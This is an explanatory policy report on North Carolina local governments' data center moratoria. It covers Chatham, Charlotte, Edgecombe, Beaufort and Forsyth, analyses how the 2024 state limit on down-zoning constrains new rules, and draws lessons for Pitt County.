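Meanwhile, the owners of 292 acres in Moncure asked the county to rezone the land from residential to heavy industrial. They hadn't named a user, but data centers came up when the planning board discussed the request in May, and members voted 7-3 to postpone their recommendation. In June, Elaine Chiosso argued that Moncure was a close-knit community that already had enough pollution. Cianciolo thought the county should judge each project on its own impacts, according to the Chatham County Planning Board (2026).

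A rezoning like this could undercut the pause. Under Chatham's existing rules, it would allow data centers by right on another 292 acres once the land had public water and sewer. The moratorium would block them for now, but the down-zoning limit might then make it hard for the county to revoke that right.

By June, Chatham County had posted the first part of a staff report on its *Data Center Moratorium* page, but no draft ordinance. This was roughly on schedule, since staff had set aside the first four months for study. The contents of any later draft and any plan to extend the pause are unconfirmed.

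Board chair Amanda Robertson spoke on October 28 at an event in Pittsboro, the county seat, held to call on Governor Josh Stein to halt data center construction statewide. Taylor (2026) reported in *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium* that organizers counted Chatham as the sixth county to call for this, after Vance, Forsyth, Richmond, Durham and Buncombe. A statewide halt would probably require action by the legislature, where the 2026 bill died in committee.

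Without an extension, Chatham's pause ends on February 11, 2027. If the commissioners hold their hearing on new rules that day, the first newspaper notice must run between January 17 and February 1. If they adopt no new rules, data centers will again be allowed by right on heavy industrial land with public water and sewer.

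## Charlotte: a longer pause and the state limit on down-zoning

In autumn 2026, Charlotte, the state's largest city, had a pause that was about to expire and no new rules ready, as Chatham may in February. The city council had adopted a 150-day pause on June 8. On October 26, it extended the pause to no later than October 18, 2027. The council wanted more time for research, and several members also hoped state law would change. Since December 2024, North Carolina has barred local governments from "down-zoning" land without its owners' written consent, and Charlotte's zoning already allowed data centers. Pitt County will have to follow the same law when it writes permanent rules.

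### How a divided council came to agree

The council tied on an early motion to schedule a hearing, and Mayor Vi Lyles, who votes only to break ties, voted it down, according to Government Technology. Council member Ed Driggs thought a pause was right but worried that the city didn't know which projects it would affect. Kimberly Owens, who voted no, wanted to understand the issue herself before she listened to a full room.

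About 50 protesters gathered outside the May 26 hearing, some with pages of a petition against a data center that American Tower wanted to build in east Charlotte. The petition had nearly 6,000 signatures, according to Public Radio East's *Charlotte residents demand moratorium on data centers during public hearing* (2026). Only five of the 36 speakers did not support a pause, according to Bisnow's *Charlotte Locals Speak Out Against Data Centers*. Besides water, power and noise, speakers worried about groundwater contamination and about who would dismantle a data center after it closed.

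Collin Brown, of the firm Alexander Ricks, told the council that data centers "are becoming like utilities and roads," according to WCCB Charlotte's *Charlotte Residents weigh in on proposed data center moratorium*. Other opponents of the pause said people were applying facts about hyperscale sites to all data centers. They also argued that state law would stop the city from changing its zoning after the pause, and this legal limit turned out to be the council's main difficulty.

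The June 8 vote was unanimous. Council member Victoria Watlington said the city needed to agree on the facts before it could discuss good policy, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day data center moratorium* (2026). Staff's proposed reasons for the ordinance included environmental concerns, the jump in size between existing data centers and those under construction, and the city's limited legal authority. Staff planned to spend the first 75 days on research and the other 75 on changes to the city code.

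### The pause stopped only the smallest project

A June presentation by the City of Charlotte (2026) lists four data centers in development and how the pause would affect each:

| Project | Building size | Expected power | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerHouse Charlotte | 1.25 million square feet | 300–500 MW | None, because the council approved a conditional rezoning in 2023 |
| Digital Realty, Moores Chapel Road | 2.34 million square feet, plus offices | 400 MW | None, because the council approved a conditional rezoning in 2025 |
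| Digital Uptown | 165,000 square feet | 12 MW | None, because the by-right project was already in permitting |
| American Tower | Up to 40,000 square feet | 3 MW | Paused |

The exempt projects total 712 to 912 MW, while the pause stopped 3 MW. Greensboro's 10 MW threshold would have allowed the American Tower project.

Axios reported that PowerHouse's exemption covers its first phase, so any later phase may need to wait. The city postponed American Tower's June rezoning hearing until after November 5, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte delays data center hearing after 150‑day moratorium*. With the extension, the hearing could wait until October 2027.

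Charlotte's pause can still affect projects that nobody has proposed yet. The city allows data centers by right in eight zoning districts, some of them next to homes, so without a pause a developer could get one approved with no council vote. But the council acted too late for the largest sites. Pitt has no documented approvals of this kind, and a pause there could cover nearly all future projects.

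Charlotte's staff also proposed exempting facilities that mainly support the internal operations of a business, hospital, government or similar institution, as long as they don't sell data processing to outsiders as a main service. The exemption would cover a hospital's server building of any size, but planners would have to check who used the computers.

### Why the council wanted another year

In September, deputy city manager Alyson Craig said staff might ask for nine more months to work on issues such as air pollution monitoring and noise limits, according to WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months* (2026). Council member Dimple Ajmera agreed that too little time remained before November 5. "That's why we have to take our time to get this right," she told WSOC-TV.

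By the October 12 hearing, the proposal had grown to as much as 11 months, Turner reported. Residents and construction workers took opposite sides at the hearing. Labor unions had told council members that the moratorium was keeping them from new work. Council member Danté Anderson called data centers an economic opportunity expanding across the country, but the vote to extend the moratorium was again unanimous.

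WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026) reports that members extended the pause because they wanted more study and were waiting for the legislature to decide whether to regulate data centers itself, whether to pause them statewide, and whether to return some zoning authority to cities. LaWana Mayfield was still asking how far a data center should be from homes. Owens, who had opposed the early hearing, now said the council had no other option, according to WHQR's *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (2026).

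Charlotte's pause will last 497 days, or about 16 months, if it runs its full term. Many North Carolina governments treat a year as the limit, and state law requires new facts or conditions to justify an extension. It is doubtful that waiting for the legislature counts as a new fact, because city staff had already told the council on June 1 that the legislature might act in 2026. The World Resources Institute report's findings might be a better justification. It is unconfirmed which facts the extension ordinance relies on.

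The city plans to hire a consultant during the extension to draft detailed requirements, and its community task force will keep working on recommendations. Both would help with rules the city already has the power to adopt, but the city needs a change to the 2024 law to adopt the rest.

### What the 2024 law prohibits

The zoning change was near the end of Session Law 2024-57, a 132-page Hurricane Helene relief bill. Governor Roy Cooper vetoed the bill on November 26, 2024, and the legislature overrode the veto on December 11, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Disaster Relief-3/Budget/Various Law Changes* (2024). The zoning change took effect that day and also applied to ordinances that local governments had adopted in the previous 180 days.

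Under the law, no one may initiate, enact or enforce a down-zoning "without the written consent" of every owner whose land it would affect. A zoning ordinance is a down-zoning if it affects land in any of three ways:

- by "decreasing the development density of the land"
- by "reducing the permitted uses of the land" to fewer than its "previous usage" allowed
- by "creating any type of nonconformity on land not in a residential zoning district"

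A nonconformity is a use, building or lot that was legal when it began but doesn't meet a newer rule. Zoning ordinances normally let these continue. Under the 2024 law, a county can't create one in a commercial or industrial district unless the owner agrees.

Before the change, state law stopped people from asking to down-zone a neighbor's land without the neighbor's consent, but a county or town could down-zone land on its own initiative. A National Law Review commentary quotes an older North Carolina case in which the court described zoning as "subject to amendment or repeal at the will of the governing agency."

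The case for the law is fairness, since a company that pays extra for land because it is zoned industrial could otherwise lose much of that value in one vote. However, vested rights and permit choice already protected owners with an approval or a complete application. The 2024 law also protects owners who have done nothing with their land. A critic argues in a Carolina Journal opinion article that the law goes well beyond curbing abuse and is hardest on smaller municipalities.

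Legislators have introduced many bills to undo the state limits on down-zoning. *Planning and Zoning Law Bulletin No. 36* (Joyce, Lovelady and Morris 2026) lists a dozen local bills, including one for Mecklenburg County, where Charlotte is located, and three statewide bills. Only the town of Mills River won an exemption, which allowed it to adopt its unified development ordinance. The limits were otherwise unchanged in February 2026, and Charlotte's staff still described them as current law in August. No later amendment is confirmed.

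A separate law, Session Law 2026-41, lets trade associations sue on behalf of their members when a local government breaks state law or exceeds its authority over building and development. If the association wins, the court must award it attorney's fees, according to REBIC's *2 For Tuesday* (2026). REBIC, whose members are in real estate and building, says only associations whose members have a direct legal stake can sue. A county that tightens its data center rules could therefore be sued by an industry group with more money for lawyers than any one landowner. The law also expressly extends permit choice to rezonings and conditional zoning.

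### Why it binds Charlotte so tightly

In the city's June list of 13 local governments with proposed or adopted data center pauses, Charlotte was the only one that had already defined data centers. That would normally be an advantage, but once a city lists a use as permitted, removing it takes that option away from every owner in the district. *Twilight Zone?* (2026), an article in the Wake Forest Law Review, uses data centers as an example: if a zone allows them, a city can't bar new ones there and exempt existing ones unless all the affected owners agree in writing. A single owner could therefore block the change.

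In August, City of Charlotte staff told a council committee that the city could not remove data centers, as the UDO now defines them, from the districts that allow them. Staff were still evaluating whether the city could redefine data centers and add requirements for "high-intensity" ones. The idea would be for the city to treat a huge AI campus as a new use it never approved.

That will be difficult because the existing definition is broad. It covers employee-only buildings that house computer systems, and it expressly includes cloud storage and "server farms." A developer could argue that an AI campus is a very large server farm, and that the city is trying to take back permission it gave in the UDO.

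Staff thought the city could require developers to give neighbors more notice and to submit plans for saving energy, controlling noise and eventually dismantling the site. The city could also update its noise ordinance, which covers all kinds of property. These measures are useful, but none of them lets the council refuse a by-right project because of its location. If the legislature doesn't act by October 2027, the council may have little more control over location than it had before the pause.

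### Two parcels under the same law

Suppose two counties each have 400 acres of vacant industrial land, with no permits or applications. The first county's ordinance allows data centers by right. The second county's ordinance doesn't mention them and prohibits any use it doesn't list.

| What the county wants to do | Data centers allowed by right | Data centers not mentioned, and unlisted uses prohibited |
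|---|---|---|
| Ban data centers | Needs every affected owner's consent | Can simply leave the prohibition in place |
| Require a special use permit | Lawyers are unsure | Should be possible, because it adds a use |
| Require buildings to be 500 feet from the property line instead of 100 | May reduce density and need consent | Can include 500 feet in the rules for the new use |

*Limits on "Down-Zoning"* (Lovelady, 2024) concludes that it is unclear whether moving a use from the by-right list to the special permit list is a down-zoning. The uncertainty arises because the law refers to "permitted uses" without defining them. Under a special permit requirement, a data center would still be possible, but the owner would have to prove its case at a hearing.

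The setback rule could affect density. If the 400 acres form a square, a 100-foot setback on all sides leaves about 363 acres for buildings. A 500-foot setback leaves about 231 acres, more than a third less. Lovelady thinks a change like this could "potentially" count as a decrease in density. The county has one advantage because the land is vacant. No building would become nonconforming, so the third part of the definition may not apply.

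Lawyers could also argue over how to count uses. If a county removes data centers from a district and adds two other uses, the total number of allowed uses goes up. Lovelady thinks this is arguably not a down-zoning, though the more common understanding would focus on the use the owner lost. It is also unclear whether "previous usage" means what the old rules allowed or what the owner actually did with the land. If it means what the owner did, the owner of an empty field would have much weaker protection.

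The second county's advantage depends on how it treats uses that its ordinance doesn't list. If planners have already decided that a data center is a kind of warehouse, and warehouses are allowed by right, a landowner can argue that data centers were too. The Alamance County Planning Board's *April Meeting Minutes* (2026) record planning director Matthew Hoagland saying that staff must permit uses the county's ordinance doesn't list. A landowner there could claim that a new rule on data centers takes away an existing right, even though the county never chose to allow them.

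### What this means for Pitt's rules

It is unconfirmed whether Pitt's zoning ordinance lists data centers, though the Compute North case suggests the county might require a special use permit for them. If the county does require one in industrial districts, it could keep that requirement without down-zoning any land. Adding a large setback or a cap on building size would be harder, because an owner could argue that either one reduces density.

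Refusing to rezone farmland for a data center is not a down-zoning, because the owner keeps the same zoning. If the commissioners want to approve a site, a conditional rezoning would be safer than an ordinary one, because it requires the owner's consent.

The risk is greatest on industrial land, if planners would classify a data center there as some other use allowed by right. Pitt would then be in much the same position as Charlotte, even though it never decided to allow data centers. County staff could check each district early in a pause to find out. They should be careful about issuing new interpretations before the rules are ready, because Chatham's developer based part of its lawsuit on one.

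The limit on down-zoning may also affect Pitt's plan to write a whole new UDO. It applies to amendments to the text of zoning regulations as well as to maps, and in 2024 Lovelady expected it to affect complete rewrites. A county might argue that a complete replacement isn't a down-zoning, even if some owners lose permitted uses, because the statutory definition of a rezoning excludes repealing a zoning map and adopting a new one for the entire jurisdiction, as Joyce and colleagues point out. Mills River asked the legislature for an exemption for its UDO, which suggests that the town didn't want to rely on that argument.

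An amendment dealing only with data centers would affect fewer landowners' plans than a new UDO and probably give fewer people a reason to sue. It would also be easier to finish within a one-year pause.

### One chance to tighten the rules

Alamance County's attorney, Rik Stevens, warned in March 2026 that the county might have only one opportunity to adopt a more restrictive ordinance. The warning is in the minutes because Lee Kimrey, a planning board member, noticed it had been left out and asked the board to add it. The minutes link it to limits on future zoning actions but don't give Stevens' full reasoning.

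Alamance has no zoning outside its cities and towns, which probably explains why he thought the county had one chance. The definition of a rezoning also excludes a county's first zoning map. Alamance might therefore be able to put strict limits on land that had none, but tightening them later could be a down-zoning.

Forty-two people spoke at the hearing on the county's pause, and several asked for zoning. One of them, a farmer named Henry Vines, didn't think a two-year pause was necessary but said zoning was "the only way we can do this," according to The Alamance News' *More than three dozen residents speak out against data centers, for moratorium*. Zoning has long been unpopular with the county's rural residents.

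Pitt already has zoning, so it can't start from nothing as Alamance could. But if its ordinance doesn't now allow data centers, its first rules for them would matter in a similar way. Suppose Pitt allows them in industrial districts in 2027 with a 200-foot setback, and two years later residents can hear the cooling equipment half a mile away. Raising the setback to 1,000 feet might then require consent from every industrial landowner. If Pitt instead starts at 1,000 feet and quieter equipment makes that distance unnecessary, it can lower the setback without their consent. Starting with strict limits makes sense if the county has evidence to support them.

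Pasquotank County, around Elizabeth City in the northeast, adopted a 12-month moratorium in November 2026 after officials said state law probably prevented an outright ban, the Albemarle Observer reported on November 18. If the officials are right, the county could decide only where and under what conditions to allow data centers after the year ends, which may disappoint residents who want none at all.

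Whether they are right depends partly on how Pasquotank's current ordinance treats data centers, which is unconfirmed. Clay County has a permanent ban, so either its officials read the law differently or its ban doesn't rely on zoning. Joyce and colleagues say that amending an ordinance under a different article of Chapter 160D, such as a subdivision ordinance, could not be a down-zoning. Lovelady was more cautious in an earlier article because the law also mentions a "land development regulation," which could be broader than zoning.

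### Whether a pause is itself a down-zoning

If a one-year pause on data centers counts as reducing the permitted uses of land, almost every such pause in the state could be illegal wherever zoning allows data centers. Eco TIP asked the court to declare that Chatham's moratorium violated the state limit on down-zoning.

The developer's argument has some force on land where data centers are allowed by right. During the pause, an owner who never consented to the change can't get approval for a use the zoning permits. Charlotte's 16-month pause could look even more like a lasting reduction than Chatham's 12-month pause.

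But a pause leaves the list of permitted uses unchanged, and the use becomes available again when the pause ends. Joyce and colleagues note that Chapter 160D defines a zoning regulation as one authorized by Article 7, and the legislature authorized moratoria separately, in Article 1. When the legislature rewrote the down-zoning provision in 2024, it didn't mention moratoria. If every pause on a permitted use needed the owners' consent, the moratorium statute would have little effect. The better reading seems to be that a pause doesn't need their consent, at least if its length is reasonable.

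The Chatham ruling may not settle the down-zoning question. Law360 reports that the judge exempted the developer, but the judge could have done so because of the developer's permits and spending, without ruling on down-zoning. Until an appeals court decides that question, Pitt can reduce its risk by keeping the pause short and not promising in the ordinance to remove data centers from districts that allow them.

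### The bills Charlotte is waiting for

Charlotte's staff had counted at least nine data center bills by June 2026. The main ones, along with the bills to repeal the down-zoning limit, would have done the following:

| Bill | Main effect | Last confirmed status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 730 | Regulate large data centers' siting, cooling and power contracts | Passed the House in June, stalled in the Senate |
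| House Bill 1189 | Halt permits for data centers of 100 MW or more until August 2028 | In the House Rules Committee |
| House Bill 24 | Repeal the 2024 down-zoning limit | Not enacted |
| Senate Bills 419 and 587 | Restore local authority to down-zone | Not enacted |

Seven Democrats sponsored House Bill 1180, which went to the House Rules Committee on May 4. LegiScan's *Data Center Amendments* (2026) lists no later action. As of December 5, 2026, none of these bills is confirmed to have become law.

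Senate Bill 730 advanced the furthest. Besides its rules on cooling and contracts, it would have barred local governments from offering incentives to data centers and provided for site assessments at data centers of 100 MW or more. Local officials who required an assessment would have had to use it to decide whether the project was consistent with their ordinances and land use plan, according to WHQR's *NC bill proposes data center regulations* (2026).

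The bill would have left existing local zoning authority alone, according to a UNC School of Government summary, and it would not have repealed the down-zoning limit. The assessments would have applied to requests for rezonings, special exceptions, and conditional or special use permits, so by-right projects, which Charlotte has the most trouble controlling, could apparently have gone ahead without one.

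Much of the opposition was about other parts of the bill. Representative Pricey Harrison, a Greensboro Democrat, praised the data center provisions in committee. But the bill also offered help to coal plants and put the state's long-term climate goal at risk, and only two Democrats joined Republicans in voting for it, according to *Stringent data center bill clears North Carolina state House* (Skibell, 2026).

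Some local officials fear that the legislature will take away more of their power. Frank Lay, an attorney and Clyde's mayor pro tem, told residents in April that state lawmakers were looking at ending local control over data centers. The legislature has limited local power before, as when it used the 2023–24 budget to bar cities and counties from regulating plastic bags and most other packaging.

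The western lawmakers and candidates who answered questions for the Smoky Mountain News' *Clyde enacts moratorium as broader data center fight builds* all opposed such a move on data centers, including Karl Gillespie, the House majority whip. Senator Kevin Corbin said he hadn't heard any discussion of it in Raleigh. They represent only one part of the state, but their answers make an imminent takeover look less likely than Lay suggested.

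A new legislature convenes in January 2027, and sponsors will have to refile any unfinished bills. Charlotte's extension gives the city most of that year to see what passes. A one-year pause in Pitt starting in November or December 2026 would cover about the same period, but the county would still need a draft that works under current law in case no bill passes.

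## Edgecombe and Beaufort: pauses in two adjoining counties

Charlotte allowed data centers by right before the state limited down-zoning. Edgecombe County, which adjoins Pitt to the northwest, began allowing them by right in November 2025, almost 11 months after the limit took effect. At the time, a developer was trying to buy county land for a 900 MW campus. Nine months later, after the developer had left, Edgecombe's commissioners voted for a two-year pause. Beaufort County, to Pitt's east, approved a one-year pause in October 2026. No data center project has come to light there.

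### An industrial park that kept losing its tenants

Edgecombe County owns land in Kingsboro Business Park, between Rocky Mount and Tarboro. When the North Carolina Governor's Office (2024) announced that Natron Energy would build a battery factory there, it noted that a study had named the site the state's top megasite. Natron promised 1,000 jobs and a $1.4 billion investment, then shut down, according to Carolina Public Press' *Finding hope in Edgecombe after latest job creator doesn't pan out*. Triangle Tyre, a Chinese tire maker, had already backed out. Natron had paid the county $700,000 over seven months for exclusive rights to the park, and the county turned other companies away. Edgecombe was tied with Halifax County for the highest unemployment in the state.

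Energy Storage Solutions, a developer based in Rocky Mount, proposed data centers at two sites in the county. The first was in Tarboro, where the town council rejected its permit application 6-1 in September 2025 and the company sued. The town's site would have had 300 MW, according to Fox Business' *North Carolina residents fight back against massive tech project*, and Connect CRE's *Energy Storage Solutions Seeking Permit for $6.4B NC Data Center* gives the cost. Accounts of the second site, at Kingsboro, differ:

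| | Tarboro | Kingsboro, larger version | Kingsboro, smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 300 MW | 900 MW | 300 MW |
| Investment | $6.4 billion | $19.2 billion | $6 billion |
| Permanent jobs | 500 | 1,000 | Not given |
| Land | About 50 acres | 300 acres | More than 100 acres |

WHQR's *Proposed Edgecombe County data center draws criticism during county meeting* (2025) describes the larger version, and Public Radio East's *Opposition mounts to proposed large data center in Edgecombe County* (2025) gives its acreage. The opponents' MoveOn petition, *Don't Sell Edgecombe County to Big Tech Polluter Interests!*, describes the smaller version, whose acreage is the amount the company finally offered to buy.

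The larger Kingsboro plan was exactly three times the Tarboro plan in both power and cost. The company may have multiplied a standard 300 MW design, in which case the $19.2 billion figure provides little information about this site. An industry directory page, Data Center Map's *Kingsboro NetZero Campus*, lists eight data centers there totaling 300 MW, which could have been a first phase or a scaled-back project. The land fits 300 MW better than 900 MW, because recent projects have used at least half an acre per megawatt, and 900 MW would need at least 450 acres.

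### The case for the project

County manager Eric Evans told Carolina Public Press that officials didn't want a typical data center, which would take all the county's spare electricity and employ few people. He thought this one was different because it would also have a gas power plant and a carbon capture operation, both of which need staff. At a county hearing, supporters said the company would help existing industry by selling surplus power to the grid.

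Dan Shaffer, the company's president, estimated that the campus would pay an average of $75 million a year in taxes over its first seven years, WHQR reported. The county's budget was $82 million. If the company built only 300 MW, a proportional tax payment would be $25 million a year, nearly a third of the budget.

The estimate of 1,000 jobs was weaker. Shaffer said the data centers' tenants, whom the company hadn't named, would employ the workers. At about 50 workers per building, which is typical in Virginia, the eight buildings would employ about 400 people. The power plant would add some jobs, but the estimate still looks optimistic.

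### What the county allowed in November 2025

On November 3, 2025, Edgecombe's commissioners made data centers a by-right use in the county's General Industrial (M-2) district. The fullest account is Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *Edgecombe County OKs UDO change to allow data centers* (2025). Carolina Public Press confirms that the board permitted data centers that month and set standards for noise and distance from property lines. The exact figures below come from the summary, though the county's ordinance would be the authority on them.

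Developers had to do the following:

- keep at least 100 feet from property lines, or 500 feet where the site borders a residential lot with a house
- hold a neighborhood meeting before the planning board considered the project
- show that public utilities had enough power and water for the site
- engineer the project so that noise at the property line would not exceed 60 dBA
- pay for an outside expert, chosen by the county, to verify the noise level

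Staff had first proposed 60 dBA by day and 50 at night. The commissioners also considered 70 and 55, or a limit based on the existing background noise. They settled on 60 in the final motion, but it is unclear whether they kept the lower night limit. The night limit matters because, if the machines were 500 feet inside the property line, noise of 60 dBA at the line could still be about 54 at a house 500 feet beyond it, well above the levels that health guidelines recommend at night.

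The same amendment treated cryptocurrency mines more strictly. A mine needs a conditional rezoning or a place in a larger planned development, so the commissioners can refuse it. They gave up that power over data centers, even though data centers and mines can look and sound much alike.

They also gave up some bargaining power. The developers offered bonds that would pay to dismantle the site if it closed, but staff said the county couldn't demand bonds from every by-right project. It could ask for them in a conditional rezoning or when it sold its own land, so it still had some control at Kingsboro, where it was the seller.

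### The fight over Kingsboro

Residents formed Edgecombe Neighbors for Data Center Accountability later that month. More than 60 people came to a meeting at a local church on November 25, according to Sound Rivers' *Kingsboro data center concerns spark big turnout* (2025). The commissioners had planned to vote on December 1 on selling the land, but took the item off the agenda because the company hadn't sent them a proposal.

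Opponents worried about noise, electric bills and water. Katey Zimmerman, the Pamlico-Tar Riverkeeper, said the project could use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, which the city of Rocky Mount would supply from the Tar River. The county was in severe drought at the time. But Shaffer told WHQR he didn't know how much water the project would need, so neither side had a design to base an estimate on.

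Air pollution was a more specific concern. Shaffer planned 1,800 MW of mostly gas-fired generation, twice what the data centers would draw, so that the site could keep running during repairs. Opponents pointed to xAI's data center in Memphis, where news outlets had reported 35 unpermitted gas turbines. Sound Rivers reports that Edgecombe's commissioners had visited the Memphis site earlier in 2025, and that an assistant county manager compared the Kingsboro project to it at the church meeting. Zimmerman had the impression that he supported the project, so he may have meant the comparison as reassurance.

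Kingsboro had been through a similar fight in 1995, when residents organized against a slaughterhouse that would have processed 30,000 hogs a day. Its backers promised 2,000 jobs, and it would have taken 6 million gallons of water a day from the Tar. Residents kept it out, and the shopping company QVC later opened a distribution center there, which burned down in 2021. Janice Bulluck, who organized after the church meeting and during the later petition drive, praised QVC for employing local people. Many other opponents also told WHQR they would accept a different industry.

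### Why the developer left

In early 2026, the county set up an advisory group that included Zimmerman and several members of the opposition group. Its most popular recommendation was a ban on hyperscale data centers, according to Sound Rivers' *Data Center report delivered to Edgecombe commissioners* (2026). Evans presented the group's report in late June and advised the board not to make any decisions yet. Residents delivered a petition with 1,600 signatures at the same meeting. The company still hadn't given the county an application, a full proposal or proof of funding.

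The commissioners voted that month to schedule a hearing on a two-year pause. In early July, the company withdrew its offer for the land, and the commissioners later voted to return its deposit. The price of the land and the size of the deposit are unconfirmed.

The company's president said its investors had "insisted" on pursuing projects in "friendlier communities," according to TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026). He expected to settle the Tarboro lawsuit and said the company wouldn't build there. In Sound Rivers' *Developer withdraws offer for data-center land purchase* (2026), Zimmerman gave the residents all the credit.

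Both accounts attribute the company's departure to local opposition, and the timing supports them, since it left within weeks of the advisory report and the vote to hold a hearing. But the company had not shown the county in eight months how it would pay for the project, so it may have blamed local opposition for the end of a project it couldn't finance anyway. Natron, which had also promised 1,000 jobs at Kingsboro, ran out of money without any local campaign against it.

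On August 3, the commissioners approved the pause 5-0, with two of the seven members absent and no discussion before the vote, according to Sound Rivers. Zimmerman said the pause would give the county time to rewrite its development rules. Why the county chose a pause over the ban its advisers wanted is unconfirmed, but state law may have been one reason, as it was in Pasquotank County.

### What happens to the by-right rule in 2028

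If Edgecombe changes nothing before the pause ends, around August 2028, data centers will again be allowed by right in the M-2 district under the 2025 standards. The county would probably then need consent from every affected landowner to remove that right, because of the limit on down-zoning.

The county owns land at Kingsboro, so it can consent to stricter zoning for its own parcels or refuse to sell them for a data center. Either step protects the site residents fought over, as long as future commissioners agree with those residents. Neither step restricts privately owned M-2 land nearby, where an owner could wait until the pause ends and then file a plan that meets the 2025 standards.

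The county has more freedom to tighten the noise rule. A nighttime limit of 50 dBA would keep data centers as a permitted use and wouldn't reduce the area available for building. A developer might still sue if the limit were too low for any large site to meet.

Zimmerman hopes the legislature will change the down-zoning law before the pause ends. A two-year pause allows more time for that than Charlotte's, but it is harder to defend because Gates County scheduled only 12 months for its study, drafting and hearings, and Edgecombe already has an advisory report to start from. However, the developer with the most obvious reason to sue has left.

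Edgecombe could have avoided most of this by requiring a conditional rezoning for data centers, as it did for crypto mines. The commissioners could then have approved the Kingsboro project if they liked it and refused the next one. Pitt can still require a conditional rezoning in any district that doesn't already allow data centers.

### Beaufort pauses without a known project

*Vote on proposed one-year data center moratorium in Beaufort County postponed* (Weston, 2026) reports that the county's commissioners moved their vote on a one-year pause from September 14, 2026, to October 5 to give residents more time to comment. Weston reported on October 7 that they had approved the pause, citing the need to study effects such as heavy electricity use and noise from cooling systems. The vote count, the types of data center covered and whether any developer had approached the county are unconfirmed.

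A three-week delay does little harm unless a developer uses it to apply under the old rules. In Edgecombe, the company needed to buy its site from the county, so the commissioners could delay the project by postponing the sale. Beaufort could not delay a project on private land this way.

Weston (2026) reports in *Beaufort County forms committee to develop data center regulations* that by December 8, Beaufort had formed a committee to recommend where to allow data centers and what restrictions to impose. If the pause began on October 5, about ten months of it remained.

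Beaufort may benefit because its committee can advise the board before the board writes its rules. Edgecombe asked for advice after it had allowed data centers by right, and its advisers then recommended a ban it may have no power to adopt. How much freedom Beaufort's board has still depends on the county's existing ordinances.

### Whether the pauses moved anyone next door

No documented case exists of a developer leaving Edgecombe or Beaufort for Pitt because of a pause. Energy Storage Solutions didn't name its "friendlier communities," and it withdrew about a month before Edgecombe adopted the pause, so at most the prospect of one made it leave. If the company's own description is accurate, it has plenty of other places to go. Baxtel's *Energy Storage Solutions LLC*, a directory entry, credits the founders with dozens of sites near substations and transmission lines, and a pipeline of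 more than 7,500 MW.

Halifax County approved an amended economic development agreement with a different company, Quiet Data Centers Halifax, in September 2026. Its board then turned to a hearing on a moratorium, according to Martin's *With data center EDA approved, board now eyes hearing on moratorium*. Nothing connects the company to Edgecombe, so the timing, about six weeks after Edgecombe's vote, is weak evidence that a developer moved next door. The amended agreement also suggests that negotiations had been going on for some time. The rumored project in Greene County has no named developer to trace.

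Campaigners worked across county lines, starting before the pauses. *Updates On the Fight Against Data Centers* (Masri, 2025) describes how Rania Masri of NCEJN spoke to Edgecombe residents in November 2025. Her organization urged people to attend Pitt's board meeting in September 2026. Sound Rivers opposed the crypto mine in Greenville in 2022 and had its Riverkeeper on Edgecombe's advisory group in 2026. Edgecombe's vote may have encouraged people in Pitt, where commissioners asked for their own staff report two weeks later. But governments across the state were adopting pauses that summer, so the dates alone don't prove that Edgecombe's decision led to Pitt's.

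Pitt has a more direct reason to watch Edgecombe because it lies downstream on the Tar River, which flows from Rocky Mount past Tarboro to Greenville and supplies Greenville's drinking water. A data center at Kingsboro that evaporated millions of gallons a day would leave less water for everyone downstream, and Pitt's commissioners would have no vote on it, whether or not they adopted their own pause.

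## Forsyth, Davidson and Chowan: arguments against a pause

Edgecombe's and Beaufort's commissioners approved their pauses, but some other North Carolina boards heard the same fears from residents and refused. Forsyth County, around Winston-Salem, wouldn't hold a hearing on a pause. Davidson County, just to its south, adopted stricter rules instead. Chowan County, in the northeast, passed a one-year pause by a single vote.

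| County | Proposed pause | What the board did in 2026 | Local project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stokes | Six months | Rejected it on July 13 | Project Delta, a hyperscale proposal in Walnut Cove |
| Forsyth | 180 days, for large data centers | Declined to hold a hearing, around the end of September | Project Iron Spur in Rural Hall, which the board had already turned down |
| Davidson | Length unconfirmed | Rejected it in late October and tightened its rules | None confirmed |
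| Chowan | One year | Approved it 3-2 on November 23 | None |

The vote counts in Stokes, Forsyth and Davidson are unconfirmed.

### Forsyth turns down a project, then a pause

In July, Forsyth's commissioners voted 5-2 against rezoning about 129 acres for a hyperscale data center in Rural Hall, a town north of Winston-Salem, according to WFAE's *Forsyth Commission votes down Rural Hall data center proposal* (Diaz, 2026). The site is across from the town hall. Residents and the county planning board objected to the noise and the likely effects on the environment and property values, and the dispute produced more than 400 emails in six months. Commissioner Gray Wilson didn't think the board should "cram it down everybody's throat." The commissioners made clear that they weren't against data centers in general.

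Rural Hall's council opposed the project but couldn't adopt a pause. WFAE reported that Mayor Terry Bennett told residents the town had no zoning ordinance of its own, so the decision belonged to the county.

The July vote gives opponents of a pause a good argument, because the board stopped an unpopular project without one. But the board could reject the project only because the land needed rezoning. Montgomery (2026) reports in *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question* that county staff said data centers were already allowed by right in many nonresidential districts, and that the state's down-zoning law limited new restrictions there.

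Commissioner Dan Besse then drafted a 180-day pause on large data centers, during which the county would review possible safeguards. He didn't have enough support to get a public hearing, according to *Forsyth rejects data-center moratorium; Besse's draft details proposed safeguards* (Montgomery, 2026). *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (Laissle, 2026) reports that the proposal failed after the county attorney raised concerns about possible lawsuits.

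The attorney's detailed reasoning is unconfirmed. The concern most likely stems from by-right zoning, since a landowner could argue that even a short pause takes away a permitted use without consent. The warning also came about two weeks after news that a judge had ruled for the developer suing Chatham County.

Besse's draft partly addressed that concern by proposing a pause half as long as Pitt's proposed one and letting small data centers continue. Where data centers were allowed by right, a pause was also the only quick way to stop a plan that met the existing standards. Fayetteville's city lawyer, Lachelle Pulliam, told her council in April that a moratorium was the "only way to pause data center development," according to the Cardinal & Pine opinion article *Why Fayetteville passed on a data center moratorium* (2026).

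Campaigners nonetheless count Forsyth among the counties that have called for a statewide halt. Opposing a county pause is compatible with supporting a statewide one, because the legislature passed the down-zoning limit itself and could order a halt despite it.

Pitt's unanimous October vote was only to hold a hearing, but Forsyth's refusal makes it look slightly more meaningful, because a board can turn down a hearing too.

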